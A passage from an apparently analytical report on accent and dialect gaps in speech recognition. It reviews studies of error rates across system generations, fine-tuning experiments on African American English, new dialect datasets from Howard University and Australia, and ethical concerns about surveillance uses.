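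This is fairly strong evidence against steady, automatic progress, but weaker evidence that the other six gaps didn't shrink. With 16 systems, a rank correlation has to be about −0.5 or stronger to be significant, so the test could easily miss a slow or uneven decline. Several systems are also versions of the same model, including three of Whisper and four of Carnegie Mellon's OWSM, so they provide less independent information than 16 unrelated systems would.

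### Measuring how far later systems fall back

Metzger and colleagues also asked how much worse a later system can be than an earlier one. For every pair of systems, they calculated

d = WER of the later system − WER of the earlier system

They kept only the pairs in which d was positive and averaged them. They call the result the mean degradation. Here is an invented example with four systems in order of release:

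| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority accent | 20% | 12% | 32% | 16% |
| Standard accent | 5% | 3% | 8% | 4% |

There are six pairs, and the later system is worse in three of them: first to third, second to third, and second to fourth. For the minority accent, the mean degradation is

(12 + 20 + 4) / 3 = 12 points

For the standard accent, it is (3 + 5 + 1) / 3 = 3 points.

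The real results show the same pattern. The worst-served accent had the higher mean degradation on all eight sets, and the difference was statistically significant on six.

| Test set | Worst-served accent | Its mean degradation | Standard accent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
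| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSSTAR, first list of short sentences | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, second list of short sentences | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

In the invented example, the minority's WER is exactly four times the standard accent's in every system, so the relative gap never changes. The minority's mean degradation is still four times as high, because the same proportional change is more points when the error rate is higher. One bad system also counts several times, so the third system accounts for 32 of the 36 points in the minority's total. The average also ignores the pairs that improved, so it can't show whether recognition got better overall.

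### The 65-point drop

The largest fall in the paper, 65 percentage points, was between OpenAI's Whisper Large v2 (released in December 2022) and Meta's MMS (released in May 2023), on short sentences read with the accent of Nkore, a language of Uganda. The two systems differed by 45 points on the other list of short sentences and by 18 on Korean-accented speech.

Whisper and MMS were released close together but have different purposes. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and its developers reported that Whisper beat it on some standard benchmarks. People transcribing English could keep using Whisper. In one of the paper's examples, from a Vietnamese speaker, Whisper correctly transcribed "without a doubt some of them have dinner engagements", while MMS produced "wit dou a doubt some of them hapdiner engagements".

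MMS is a CTC network, and made-up words like "hapdiner" are typical of that design when no language model corrects the letters. Part of the drop may therefore come from the lack of sentence context. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that MMS was trained on less accented English than Whisper.

Omnilingual, a Meta system from November 2025 that covers more than 1,600 languages, also did worse on some accents than its immediate predecessors. The paper doesn't report the mean degradation without these two systems, which would be a simple check.

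NVIDIA's Canary, a system not built for many languages, was released in July 2025 and was a top model on the Open ASR Leaderboard, with an average error of about 5%. But on two of the ALLSSTAR sets, its WER for accented speech was 6.7 and 10.1 points higher than that of Whisper models from 2022. It transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty".

### Regressions that no benchmark measures

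When developers add languages or tasks to a recognizer, they use benchmarks to check that English accuracy hasn't fallen too far. These benchmarks can only reveal losses on the kinds of speech they contain.

Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English or multilingual benchmarks in the technical reports for the ten model families they studied. Only 12 used a benchmark explicitly concerned with a variety of accents. Four reports, those for Microsoft's WavLM and Meta's MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual, included no such evaluations. (The paper's text names only three, but its table also shows a zero for SeamlessM4T.) The researchers call this a de facto language policy, extending Markl and McNulty's description of developers as language managers.

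The audit doesn't count CORAAL, a corpus of African American English, as accent-diverse. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on it, and including that evaluation would raise the total to 13 of 61. It is the only one of the 61 evaluations to use a corpus of that dialect, and none used a corpus of Chicano or Indigenous English. The count covers only published reports, and companies may well run private tests.

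Including some accented speech in a benchmark may not help if the developer looks only at the average. VoxPopuli has 29 hours of second-language English in about 1,800 hours of transcribed speech in all languages, or 1.6%. If a new model's WER on those 29 hours rose by 20 points, the average over the whole corpus would rise by only

0.016 × 20 ≈ 0.3 points

An improvement of 0.4 points on everything else would hide it, and the developer would see a slightly better score.

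In the tables that Radford and colleagues published, two NVIDIA models rank in a different order depending on the benchmark. Both models were available in September 2022.

| Test set | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Common Voice | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Switchboard | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| CORAAL | 13.5% | 19.9% |

The larger model did better on the first three sets but made nearly 50% more errors on CORAAL. Dialect may not be the cause, because the larger model also did worse on recordings of meetings and dinner parties. It may have had trouble with noisy or overlapping conversation in general. Either way, the three more popular benchmarks didn't reveal this weakness. Similarly, Beck and colleagues found that a model's average accuracy in their call-center test didn't predict how evenly it performed across accents.

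### How far the 16-system study reaches

Picking the accent with the highest error in each set makes the gap look bigger than a typical one. ALLSSTAR has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five each. If all 21 accents were equally hard to recognize, and individual speakers' error rates had an assumed standard deviation of 10 points, the average for five speakers would have a standard deviation of 10/√5 ≈ 4.5 points. The highest of 21 such averages would typically be about 1.9 standard deviations, or 8.5 points, above the true average. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points, but it could account for a good part of a smaller one.

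Some of the comparison groups are also small or poorly matched. L2-Arctic has no spontaneous speech from native speakers, so one of the researchers recorded a single sample to represent mainstream US English. In OpenSLR83, all the Irish speakers are men, while half the southern British speakers are women. Men had higher error rates than women among the groups tested in the 2020 study, so gender could explain part of the Irish gap.

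The study's main limitation for this report is the range of English in its test sets. Seven of the eight cover second-language speakers, and the other, OpenSLR83, covers regional accents from Britain and Ireland. None was designed to represent African American, Chicano or Indigenous English. OpenSLR83 is probably the closest parallel because its speakers grew up with their dialects, and it also shows the clearest long-term narrowing. Mojarad and Tang cite the study as part of their evidence for the claim that "scale has not closed the gap" for African American English, but it can support that claim only by analogy.

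### The best system available at each date

People who want accurate transcripts don't have to use the newest release, so it is fairer to compare the best systems available at each date. In the invented example, the lowest WER so far falls from 20% to 12% for the minority accent and then stays there. For the standard accent, it falls from 5% to 3%. The gap between the best systems narrows from 15 points to 9 and never widens, even though the minority accent's mean degradation is 12 points.

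Metzger and colleagues plot the error rates needed for this calculation but don't report the result. The result would probably be more favorable than their trend, since it would exclude a system like MMS once a better one existed. On L2-Arctic, at least, one of the later systems had the best result for Vietnamese-accented English.

This measure has its own weakness, because it assumes that people know which system is best for their accent. A company that buys a recognizer for its call center will probably look at average scores. In July 2025 it might have chosen Canary, even though a Whisper model nearly three years older would have worked better for some of its callers. This measure shows how well the technology could work for a speaker, while the other shows how well it might work when someone else chooses the system.

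### Repeated tests on African American English

A good repeated test would use the same recordings, transcripts and scoring rules for every system, and include a comparison group. The 2022 tests by Radford and colleagues meet all of these conditions except the last, because they have no matched white speakers. The phone calls in CallHome and Switchboard can serve as a rough comparison.

| Model | CORAAL | CallHome | Switchboard |
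|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 35.6% | 34.8% | 28.3% |
| HuBERT Large | 32.0% | 29.6% | 22.8% |
| Whisper Medium | 16.6% | 16.4% | 14.0% |
| Whisper Large | 19.4% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| Whisper Large v2 | 16.2% | 17.6% | 13.8% |

Error rates aren't comparable across columns because phone calls and interviews sound different, so the changes are more informative. Between the first and last rows, errors fell by 54% on CORAAL, 49% on CallHome and 51% on Switchboard. Recognition of African American speech improved about as much as the rest, as one would expect if broader training data reduced errors by a similar proportion for everyone.

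Whisper Large did worse than Whisper Medium on CORAAL, even though it had twice as many parameters and did better on both sets of phone calls. With a more thorough search for the best transcript, the two models scored almost the same on CORAAL, at 15.1% and 14.9%. So an apparent regression on a dialect can depend on a software setting.

A later comparison that includes white speakers, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested its three generations of models on Fair-Speech, a set of mobile-device recordings. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), Fair-Speech labels its speakers by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and location. Black speakers' WER was 41.6% with wav2vec 2.0, the oldest model, and 8.5% with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the most accurate of the newest generation.

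Between wav2vec 2.0 and Qwen3-ASR, the gap in word error rate (WER) between the worst-served and best-served groups shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio. With wav2vec 2.0, the worst-served group's WER was 41.6%, which was 1.58 times the best-served group's WER of about 26%, a difference of about 15 points. With Qwen3-ASR, the worst-served group's WER was 8.5%. White speakers' WER was 2.8%, so the best-served group's was at most 2.8%. The difference was therefore between 5.7 and 8.5 points, and the ratio was at least 3.

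The newer model gets about 33 fewer words wrong in every hundred, which someone reading captions would rightly regard as a big improvement. But the error rate fell by a smaller proportion for Black speakers than for others. The old model had been trained on audiobooks and was badly suited to recordings from phones, which inflated everyone's error rates and may have masked differences between groups.

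Greater scale seems to have helped one group of speakers and hurt another. Whisper Large v3 comes closest to the result that advocates of scale hope for, with nearly equal error rates for Black and white speakers on Fair-Speech. But it did worse than the much smaller Whisper Small on Indian-accented English because it sometimes produced text that nobody had spoken.

Average error rates can also fall without a recognizer getting better at the dialect itself. In Mojarad and Tang's tests on CORAAL, larger or better-trained versions of the same models had lower error rates overall, but the extra errors that came with a missing "is" or a shortened "test" didn't consistently decrease. The study didn't test vowels. It also cites an estimate that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open text collections, which gives large language models little chance to learn its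 grammar.

Newer results are hard to compare with those from 2020. When Li and colleagues ran Whisper Large v2 on full-length interviews, its WER was 33% in Princeville, 20% in modern Washington and 14% in Rochester, between 5 and 11 points below the 2020 medians. But the interviews include the interviewers' speech, and the newer figures aren't medians. With the Princeville audio cut into single utterances, the same model's WER was 56%, so how researchers cut up the audio made a bigger difference than the apparent progress since 2020.

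*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compared four human transcripts of the same African American speech and found that they differed, mostly in how much of the speech they recorded word for word. A recognizer's measured accuracy can therefore change when only the reference transcript changes.

### Testing the same product twice

Unlike these comparisons, *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) tracked commercial products over time, sending the same recordings to Google's, Microsoft's and IBM's speech services in 2020, 2021 and 2022. On a set of 2,000 spoken digits from people with American, French and German accents, Google's accuracy rose by 20% between 2020 and 2021, but the difference between its best- and worst-served accents grew. In 2020, Google's service had been the least accurate of the three and also the most even across accents.

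Updates could also change far more of a system's answers than the change in its overall accuracy would suggest. IBM's accuracy rose by 4% between 2020 and 2021, but its answers changed for 20.6% of the recordings, so the update probably introduced new mistakes while correcting old ones. The recordings were of second-language speakers saying ten digit words, which are a poor guide to dialect vowels, but the same comparison would work just as well with interviews or word lists.

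Companies can measure progress over longer periods because they keep old versions of their recognizers. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) reports that when archived Apple models from 2017 to 2022 were tested on recordings of people who stutter, the word error rate fell at every step, from 29.5% to 19.9%. Because the developer and recordings stayed the same, this is much clearer evidence of progress than a comparison across companies. But the study had no comparison group of fluent speakers, so it can't show whether the gap narrowed. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of new training data from that of changes to the model.

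Koenecke and colleagues could do the same for dialects by sending their 4,282 matched snippets to the current versions of the five products, which would show directly how much the 16-point gap has changed. They would have to account for the possibility that companies have since trained on CORAAL. Scott and colleagues describe their 2022 results as a snapshot of products that companies update continually. Repeating their test, preferably with more than a handful of people in each group, would extend the comparison to Chicanx and Yakama speakers.

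## Adding the missing speech: training experiments and new collections

To find out whether thin coverage causes errors, researchers have to change the training speech, keep the model, test recordings and scoring the same, and see whether the errors change. Comparing two finished products can't settle the question, because they differ in design and size as well as in training speech.

Even a proper training experiment can mislead. Suppose a recognizer has a word error rate (WER) of 20% on interviews with speakers of a dialect, and 100 hours of similar interviews in its training cut the rate to 12%. Part of the gain may come from learning what interviews sound like. To check, researchers could train a second copy of the model on 100 hours of interviews with mainstream speakers. If the second copy's WER on the dialect falls to 17%, then

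gain from the dialect itself = (20 − 12) − (20 − 17) = 5 points

The main experiments on African American English have no such second copy, so the dialect may account for only part of the reported gains.

### More speakers or more accents

New recordings usually add speakers, minutes and accents together. Yong, Pratap and colleagues at Brown University and Meta varied the three separately in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025). They trained the same Meta model many times on small sets of recordings and tested it on accents missing from the training speech.

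For English, the researchers trained on Americans reading audiobooks and tested on six people whose first languages were Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese, so the English results concern second-language accents. The other two tests are closer to tests of native dialects. For Spanish, the researchers trained on speech from Mexico and tested on speech from four parts of Spain. For Mandarin, they trained on speech from Anhui province and tested on speech from seven other parts of China.

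The table shows character error rates when a fixed total amount of speech was divided among more people. These rates apply the WER formula to written characters instead of words.

| Language | Total training speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

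More speakers helped in every language, though in English nearly all of the gain came from the first five extra speakers. The dramatic Mandarin result probably occurred because the model had barely learned the task. With at least five hours of Mandarin, going from one speaker to 15 lowered the error rate only from 23.1% to 21.3%.

More minutes per speaker also helped, as long as there were several speakers. When the researchers trained the model on one American and increased that person's speech to as much as 40 hours, it kept improving on American English but stayed at around 20% on the second-language accents.

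Accent diversity made the least difference. The researchers started with 20 Americans who contributed an hour each, then replaced up to four of them with an Irish, a British, a Canadian and a New Zealand speaker. The error rate fell slightly at first, then rose again. They conclude that developers who want to handle unfamiliar accents should recruit more speakers before adding more accents.

This doesn't mean that developers can leave out the dialect they want to recognize. None of the added accents was in the test, and there is no obvious reason why a New Zealander's vowels should help with Vietnamese-accented English. Yong and colleagues treat the performance of a model trained on the tested accents as the best achievable. The label "American" also covers many accents. Fifteen American readers probably include some who pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike and some who don't, so adding speakers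 may have added accents too.

### Fine-tuning on African American English

Most experiments with dialect speech use fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing recognizer on new recordings. Huang, Kuchaiev and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Language Transfer Learning, Continuous Learning, and Domain Adaptation*, started with a model trained on 3,300 hours of public English, including LibriSpeech, Common Voice and Switchboard. They fine-tuned it on 88.6 hours of CORAAL, the corpus of interviews with African Americans, and tested it on 11 held-out CORAAL speakers.

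Google researchers Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, using a voice-search recognizer and about 8.4 million customer queries that software had classified as African American English. In *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, Coats (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper on 344 hours of interviews from the American South, recorded between 1969 and 1983. The interviews cover Southern speech in general, but Coats also tested the model on CORAAL.

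| Experiment | WER on African American English | WER on other speech |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, CORAAL only | 50.9% to 25.1% | 3.4% to 20.8% (newspaper text read aloud) |
| Huang and colleagues, CORAAL plus read newspaper text | 50.9% to 25.9% | 3.4% to 5.6% (newspaper text read aloud) |
| Coats, Whisper Large v3 | 23.0% to 19.1% | 5.1% to 6.5% (Southerners reading sentences) |
| Garg and colleagues | 6.5% to 6.0% | 5.2% to 5.2% (mainstream queries) |

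The first row has the largest gain and the largest loss. After fine-tuning on 88.6 hours of CORAAL, the model made half as many errors on African American speakers but about six times as many on newspaper text read aloud, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing newspaper recordings into the fine-tuning prevented most of this loss and worsened the CORAAL result by less than one point. A developer can therefore improve recognition for one group without losing much accuracy for another by continuing to train on both.

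Training on mainstream speech also improved recognition of the dialect. When Huang and colleagues trained the same large network on CORAAL alone, its WER on CORAAL was 60.2%, which was worse than the WER of the model trained without that corpus. The best results came from training on thousands of hours of other English and then on a modest amount of the dialect.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the dialect's sounds, because the added recordings and the test recordings came from the same interview project, with the same rooms, microphones and transcription rules. A second experiment in the paper partly addresses this problem. Fine-tuning the same starting model on 1,856 hours of sentences read by Singaporeans lowered its WER on similar readings from 22.5% to 10.0%. Much of the original training speech was also read aloud, so speaking style is a less likely explanation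 for this gain. Accent probably contributed a good deal, though recording conditions could still matter.

Transcription habits are a more obvious alternative explanation for the improvement in Coats's experiment. Whisper tends to leave out "um" and correct grammar, turning "growed" into "grew". The fine-tuned model learned to keep such words, as human transcribers of interviews do, which lowers its WER on CORAAL even if it recognizes speech sounds no better than before.

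The results on Southern speakers in Common Voice support this suspicion. If the model had mainly learned Southern vowels, it should have improved on Southerners reading sentences, but five of the six Whisper sizes got worse. But people use fewer dialect forms when they read aloud, so there may have been little for the new training to improve. Coats suggests that features shared by Southern and African American English, such as "tahm" for "time" and some vowel mergers, helped with CORAAL. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of these features from that of the change in transcription style.

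In *Dialect-Specific Models for Automatic Speech Recognition of African American Vernacular English*, Dorn (2019) trained one model only on African American speakers from Washington, DC, and another on the same speakers plus their interviewers, who spoke mainstream English. On the African American speech, the first model had a WER of 94% and the second 115%. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* cites this as a sign that the racial gap comes from poor representation in training data. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the citation suggests, because African American speakers supplied 72% of the utterances in the mixed training set and so weren't underrepresented in it. Both models also got nearly everything wrong, and the same people's voices were in the training and test sets.

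### Inside a Google recognizer

The experiment by Garg and colleagues deserves a closer look because it used a company's own model and its customers' speech. Google had plenty of voice queries but no reliable way of knowing which were in African American English. The researchers therefore proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a classifier to tell African American English from other varieties, using about 43 hours from CORAAL and YouTube as positive examples and recordings from Common Voice and YouTube as negative ones.
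2. They ran it on queries from Southern states and from the 70 most populous metropolitan areas, and kept the queries with a high score.
3. A larger recognizer, the "teacher", transcribed these queries.
4. They fine-tuned a smaller recognizer on the results.

Along the way, the paper gives a rare estimate of a dialect's share of a company's training speech. Only 5% of the original human-transcribed queries came from Southern states, and the classifier labeled 2% of those as African American English. That is

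0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

of the whole set, not counting speakers elsewhere in the country. The true figure is probably higher, because the classifier misses many speakers. It found 94.7% of the African American English in a test of 100 queries, but only 30.6% in the full test set, where 79.4% of the queries it flagged were correct. If those last two rates applied here, the share would be

0.1% × 0.794 / 0.306 ≈ 0.26%

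This share is still small. A share alone doesn't show how many hours the model was trained on, but a small one fits the explanation that Garg and colleagues set out to test.

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap in word error rate between African American English and mainstream English queries from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8, with no loss on mainstream speech. This is the best available evidence that thin coverage in the training data caused some of the errors in a commercial recognizer. Extra training in general is unlikely to explain the improvement, because it should have helped mainstream speakers too. The gain was smaller on queries from the large metropolitan areas, where the error rate fell from 6.6% to 6.4% for African American English and rose from 4.3% to 4.4% for mainstream English.

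Training on millions of queries closed less than half of the gap, possibly because the teacher model made transcription errors. If it wrote "cough" when a customer said "car" without an r, the smaller model would have learned the mistake. The published examples include this error, though the fine-tuned model no longer made it. Customers may also have changed their speech for the device, or some of the gap may have nothing to do with coverage. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

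Two of the paper's other claims are weaker. The first is that careful selection matters more than volume. Fine-tuning on three million Southern queries reduced the relative gap to 10.9%, compared with 15.5% for all the selected queries together, but it did so partly by making mainstream recognition worse. Both groups had lower WERs with all the selected queries, at 6.0% rather than 6.1% for African American English and 5.2% rather than 5.5% for mainstream English.

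The researchers also claim that the model improved at recognizing sounds, not only at predicting text. To test this, they compared the same two- and three-word phrases in both kinds of speech. The WER fell from 2.1% to 1.8% on African American English and rose from 1.2% to 1.3% on the rest, which they report as a 48.7% reduction in the relative gap. With 2,567 phrases, 0.3 points is only about 15 to 23 words. The direction is encouraging, but a different sample could easily change the 48.7% figure.

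All of these tests used queries that the classifier had selected. Both the training and test data excluded speakers whom it didn't recognize as using African American English, so nobody knows whether those speakers benefited. Garg and colleagues recommend testing on speech chosen another way.

### Changing what a model hears first

Many recognizers first pre-train on recordings without transcripts, which teaches them about sound in general, and then train on transcribed speech. Untranscribed recordings are much easier to collect, so it would be convenient if including dialect speech in pre-training were enough.

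Google researchers tested this with three versions of one model that differed only in pre-training (Aksënova, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Accented Speech Recognition*). All three then trained on the same 5,000 or so hours of transcribed English. These are their error rates on three parts of CORAAL:

| Pre-training speech | Atlanta | Washington, DC | Princeville |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 16.6% | 24.7% |
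| Audiobooks | 16.8% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| YouTube | 14.2% | 15.3% | 20.1% |

YouTube data helped more than audiobook data in every case, as one would expect if it contains more dialect speech. But it also contains more conversation, more background noise and possibly more hours of audio, any of which could explain the difference.

The team also tried adding about 100,000 hours of synthetic speech to the pre-training data of another model. The WER fell by 0.7 points in Atlanta and Washington but rose by 0.4 in Princeville, where speakers use the most dialect features. The software that generated the speech was trained on audiobooks, so it could add new words but probably few new vowel sounds.

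Real accented speech with transcripts had a larger effect. When Aksënova and colleagues added about 45 hours of it from public datasets, the WER on accented speech fell from 28.8% to 20.4%, while the WER on ordinary voice queries stayed at 6.7%. They don't break down the result by accent, so the improvement for African American English may have been larger or smaller than the average.

Pre-training on the wrong speech can even widen a gap. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, by Chang, Chou and colleagues, compared four pre-trained models with one that had no pre-training. The researchers kept the pre-trained parts frozen and trained a recognizer on top of each with 100 hours of audiobooks. They tested all five on 922 utterances from CORAAL and 922 from young white speakers, matched on age, gender and length. None of the recognizers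 had been trained on transcribed African American English.

| | African American speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 74.8% | 65.3% | 9.5 points | 1.15 |
| Average of four pre-trained models | 44.3% | 31.8% | 12.5 points | 1.39 |
| WavLM, the best of the four | 28.1% | 21.3% | 6.8 points | 1.32 |

Pre-training helped all speakers a great deal, but it helped the white speakers more. The difference was smallest for WavLM, whose pre-training data included podcasts and YouTube videos, while two of the other models were pre-trained only on audiobooks. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the four models also differ in how they learn. Recording quality may also explain part of every gap in the table, because the white speakers recorded in a soundproofed booth and their audio scored higher on an automatic quality rating.

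The errors in this study show why transcribed dialect speech matters. The recognizers often spelled words as they were pronounced, writing "dat" for "that" or "an" for "and". A model can learn from pre-training that these sounds occur, but only from transcripts can it learn that a speaker who says "dat" means "that". The same should be true when a speaker pronounces "pen" like "pin".

### Testing particular vowels

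The experiments so far added whole recordings, with all their vowels, consonants, grammar and background noise, so none of them shows that a shortage of raised "bat" vowels makes a recognizer write "bet". To test that, researchers could train two copies of a model on equal amounts of African American speech in the same style, with one copy trained on speakers who raise the vowel and the other on speakers who don't. They could then compare how often the two copies mistake "bat" for "bet" on new speakers who raise it.

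Mojarad and Tang argue for a related approach, in which developers who fine-tune a recognizer on dialect speech give priority to utterances with the features that cause the most errors. Mojarad and Tang also cite a 2023 study of Irish in which training data balanced by dialect still gave unequal results across dialects. This would be expected if some dialects are harder to recognize from sound, as in the invented "bet" and "bat" example, where the minority's two vowels were closer together.

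Software can also change the vowels in existing recordings. Johnson, Fan and colleagues (2022) did this for children's speech in *LPC Augment*. Their program estimates the resonances, or formants, in each slice of audio, shifts their peaks and rebuilds the sound, which changes the vowels but not the words. They tested recognizers on children from Southern California and on children from the Atlanta area, some of whom spoke African American English. The method worked better than several common ways of altering training audio, especially when the training set had no speech in the children's dialect.

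Shifting the formants comes close to the ideal experiment because it keeps the words and speakers the same. But children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, and therefore higher formants, and both vary with a child's size. The shifts may therefore have helped the recognizers cope with anatomy as much as with dialect. They also can't teach a model which vowel a dialect uses in which word, unless someone designs them to match that dialect.

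There seem to be no published training experiments for Chicano English or Yakama English. In 2022, Aksënova and colleagues cited Chicano English as a variety with little available data. Scott and colleagues tested finished products on Chicanx and Yakama speakers, but outsiders cannot retrain those products. A recognizer could probably improve somewhat with a few hours of speech in either variety, given the gains from the small collections above, but Yong and colleagues' results suggest that recordings from only a handful of speakers would not be enough.

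### The Howard University and Google collection

The largest new collection of African American English comes from Project Elevate Black Voices, a partnership between Google, which funds it, and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC. Heldreth (2023) announced the project in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, and Howard released the dataset in June 2025. It has about 600 hours of speech from 32 states, nearly four times as much as CORAAL.

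The team held events in several cities where local Black panelists talked about technology and culture, and invited the audience to contribute recordings. More than 530 people took part, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025). They answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" over three weeks and received up to $599. A Black-owned company processed the recordings, which may reduce the errors that transcribers make with an unfamiliar dialect.

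Each person contributed a little over an hour of speech on average, which roughly fits Yong and colleagues' recommendation to collect a moderate amount from each of many speakers. However, people who attend a public discussion of technology may not be typical, and they are likely to speak more carefully when answering set questions than when chatting with friends.

Howard University reports that the researchers found little natural African American English in existing speech data, because Black users change how they speak to devices. That is a good reason to collect speech separately instead of relying on customers' queries, which Garg and colleagues used.

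The public descriptions include the variety and the number of states, which is more than most datasets offer, but not how many speakers merge "pin" and "pen" or raise the vowel of "bat". Speakers from 32 states could differ a lot in both.

Howard owns the dataset and controls its licensing, and Google can use it to improve its products. Other access was initially limited to researchers and institutions at historically Black colleges and universities, who have to apply with a specific project. The restriction keeps the recordings with institutions that have ties to the speakers, but it makes independent checks harder for everyone else.

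Google and Howard do not appear to have published any gain in accuracy from the collection. Google could measure one by repeating the 2023 experiment with these recordings in place of the machine-transcribed queries and testing on speakers left out of training. Better transcripts would avoid the teacher model's mistakes. Comparing the result with a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 600 hours of mainstream speakers answering the same questions, would show how much of the gain came from the dialect.

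### Working with speakers of Aboriginal English

Around 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia speak Aboriginal English. It ranges from varieties close to standard Australian English to ones that most speakers of the standard can't understand. Google is working with the University of Western Australia to try to improve speech recognition for it. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team planned the work. The paper predates the recordings, so it has no error rates.

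The first question about a speech recognizer for Aboriginal English is whether its speakers want one. Better recognition could help with dictation, voicemail, video captions and automated phone lines for banks and government services. But some people may prefer to use standard English with machines and keep Aboriginal English for friends and family, and there is little research on this. Recognition errors can also do harm, because speakers of stigmatized varieties may blame themselves for them.

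The researchers approached Aboriginal scholars about an advisory committee before they had funding. An Indigenous-owned company designed the prompts, and participants record themselves at home. The plan covers the southwest of Western Australia, the Pilbara in the north of the state, Queensland and Alice Springs, since a model trained on one region might fail in another.

In earlier research, two of the team had recorded "yarning", an Indigenous form of group storytelling. Yarning produces everyday speech, but also stories about dispossession, trauma and suicide, which the researchers did not want to give to a technology company. For the Google project, they chose picture stories and prompts on general topics instead, and a team of Indigenous research assistants will erase any sensitive material before sharing the data. These recordings will be safer for the speakers but may contain fewer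 dialect forms.

Word error rate is also a problem, because Aboriginal English has no standard spelling. If a recognizer outputs "Cadigal" when the transcript has "Gadigal", word error rate counts an error, but the community would not, because both are spellings of the name of a Sydney people. The team plans to count accepted variants as correct and to interview community members about which errors matter. They drafted the transcription rules using more than 100 hours of YouTube videos in which Indigenous researchers had confirmed that the speakers used at least two features of Aboriginal English.

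Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that Indigenous people did not have full control of the project, because Google funds it and chose its goal. The research agreement has a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, but the clause only commits the two sides to working out together how far Australian protocols should apply.

### When better recognition does harm

Markl argues that inclusion in training data is not always good for a community. US prisons use speech recognition to monitor calls between incarcerated people and their families, friends and lawyers. A recognizer that handles more dialects would let the authorities monitor more of these calls, which might make it easier to harm the people whose speech improved it. Communities can also lose control of their recordings, or even access to them, once a company or government owns the dataset. Markl therefore wants developers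 to ask communities what they need before collecting anything, and to accept that sometimes they should not build the tool.

The prison example is persuasive where the monitoring itself is the harm, but less so where the harm comes from the recognizer's mistakes. A prison that uses a poor recognizer will miss some of what people say, but it may also act on words they never said, and those errors will most affect speakers of dialects with little coverage. Refusing to contribute speech also may not stop the monitoring, since whoever monitors the calls may be able to train a recognizer on them.

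One reply to Markl is that speakers can consent to having their speech collected. Participants in the Howard and Australian projects choose to take part, and most of the dialect speakers Liang and Wassink surveyed said they would give voice samples to improve recognition. Consent deals well with the risk to a participant's own privacy but not with the prison case, because the improved recognizer works on everyone who shares the accent, including people who never consented. A community body such as the Australian advisory committee can at least consider those people's interests, although nobody can claim to speak for all of them.

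Community ownership better addresses the loss of control. Howard kept the rights to its dataset to prevent misuse and can turn down applicants whose projects look harmful. The Australian researchers expect to make their corpus openly available, subject to the committee's advice. Open access would help independent auditors and small developers, but copies would be very hard to take back once they were in circulation.

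A license could address surveillance more directly by forbidding anyone from using the recordings to build tools for prisons or police. But if a company trains a general-purpose recognizer on the licensed speech and sells it as a service, a prison contractor can buy the service without using the recordings itself. To prevent this, the license would have to cover the trained model and bind the company's customers, and the community would need a way to find out who those customers are.
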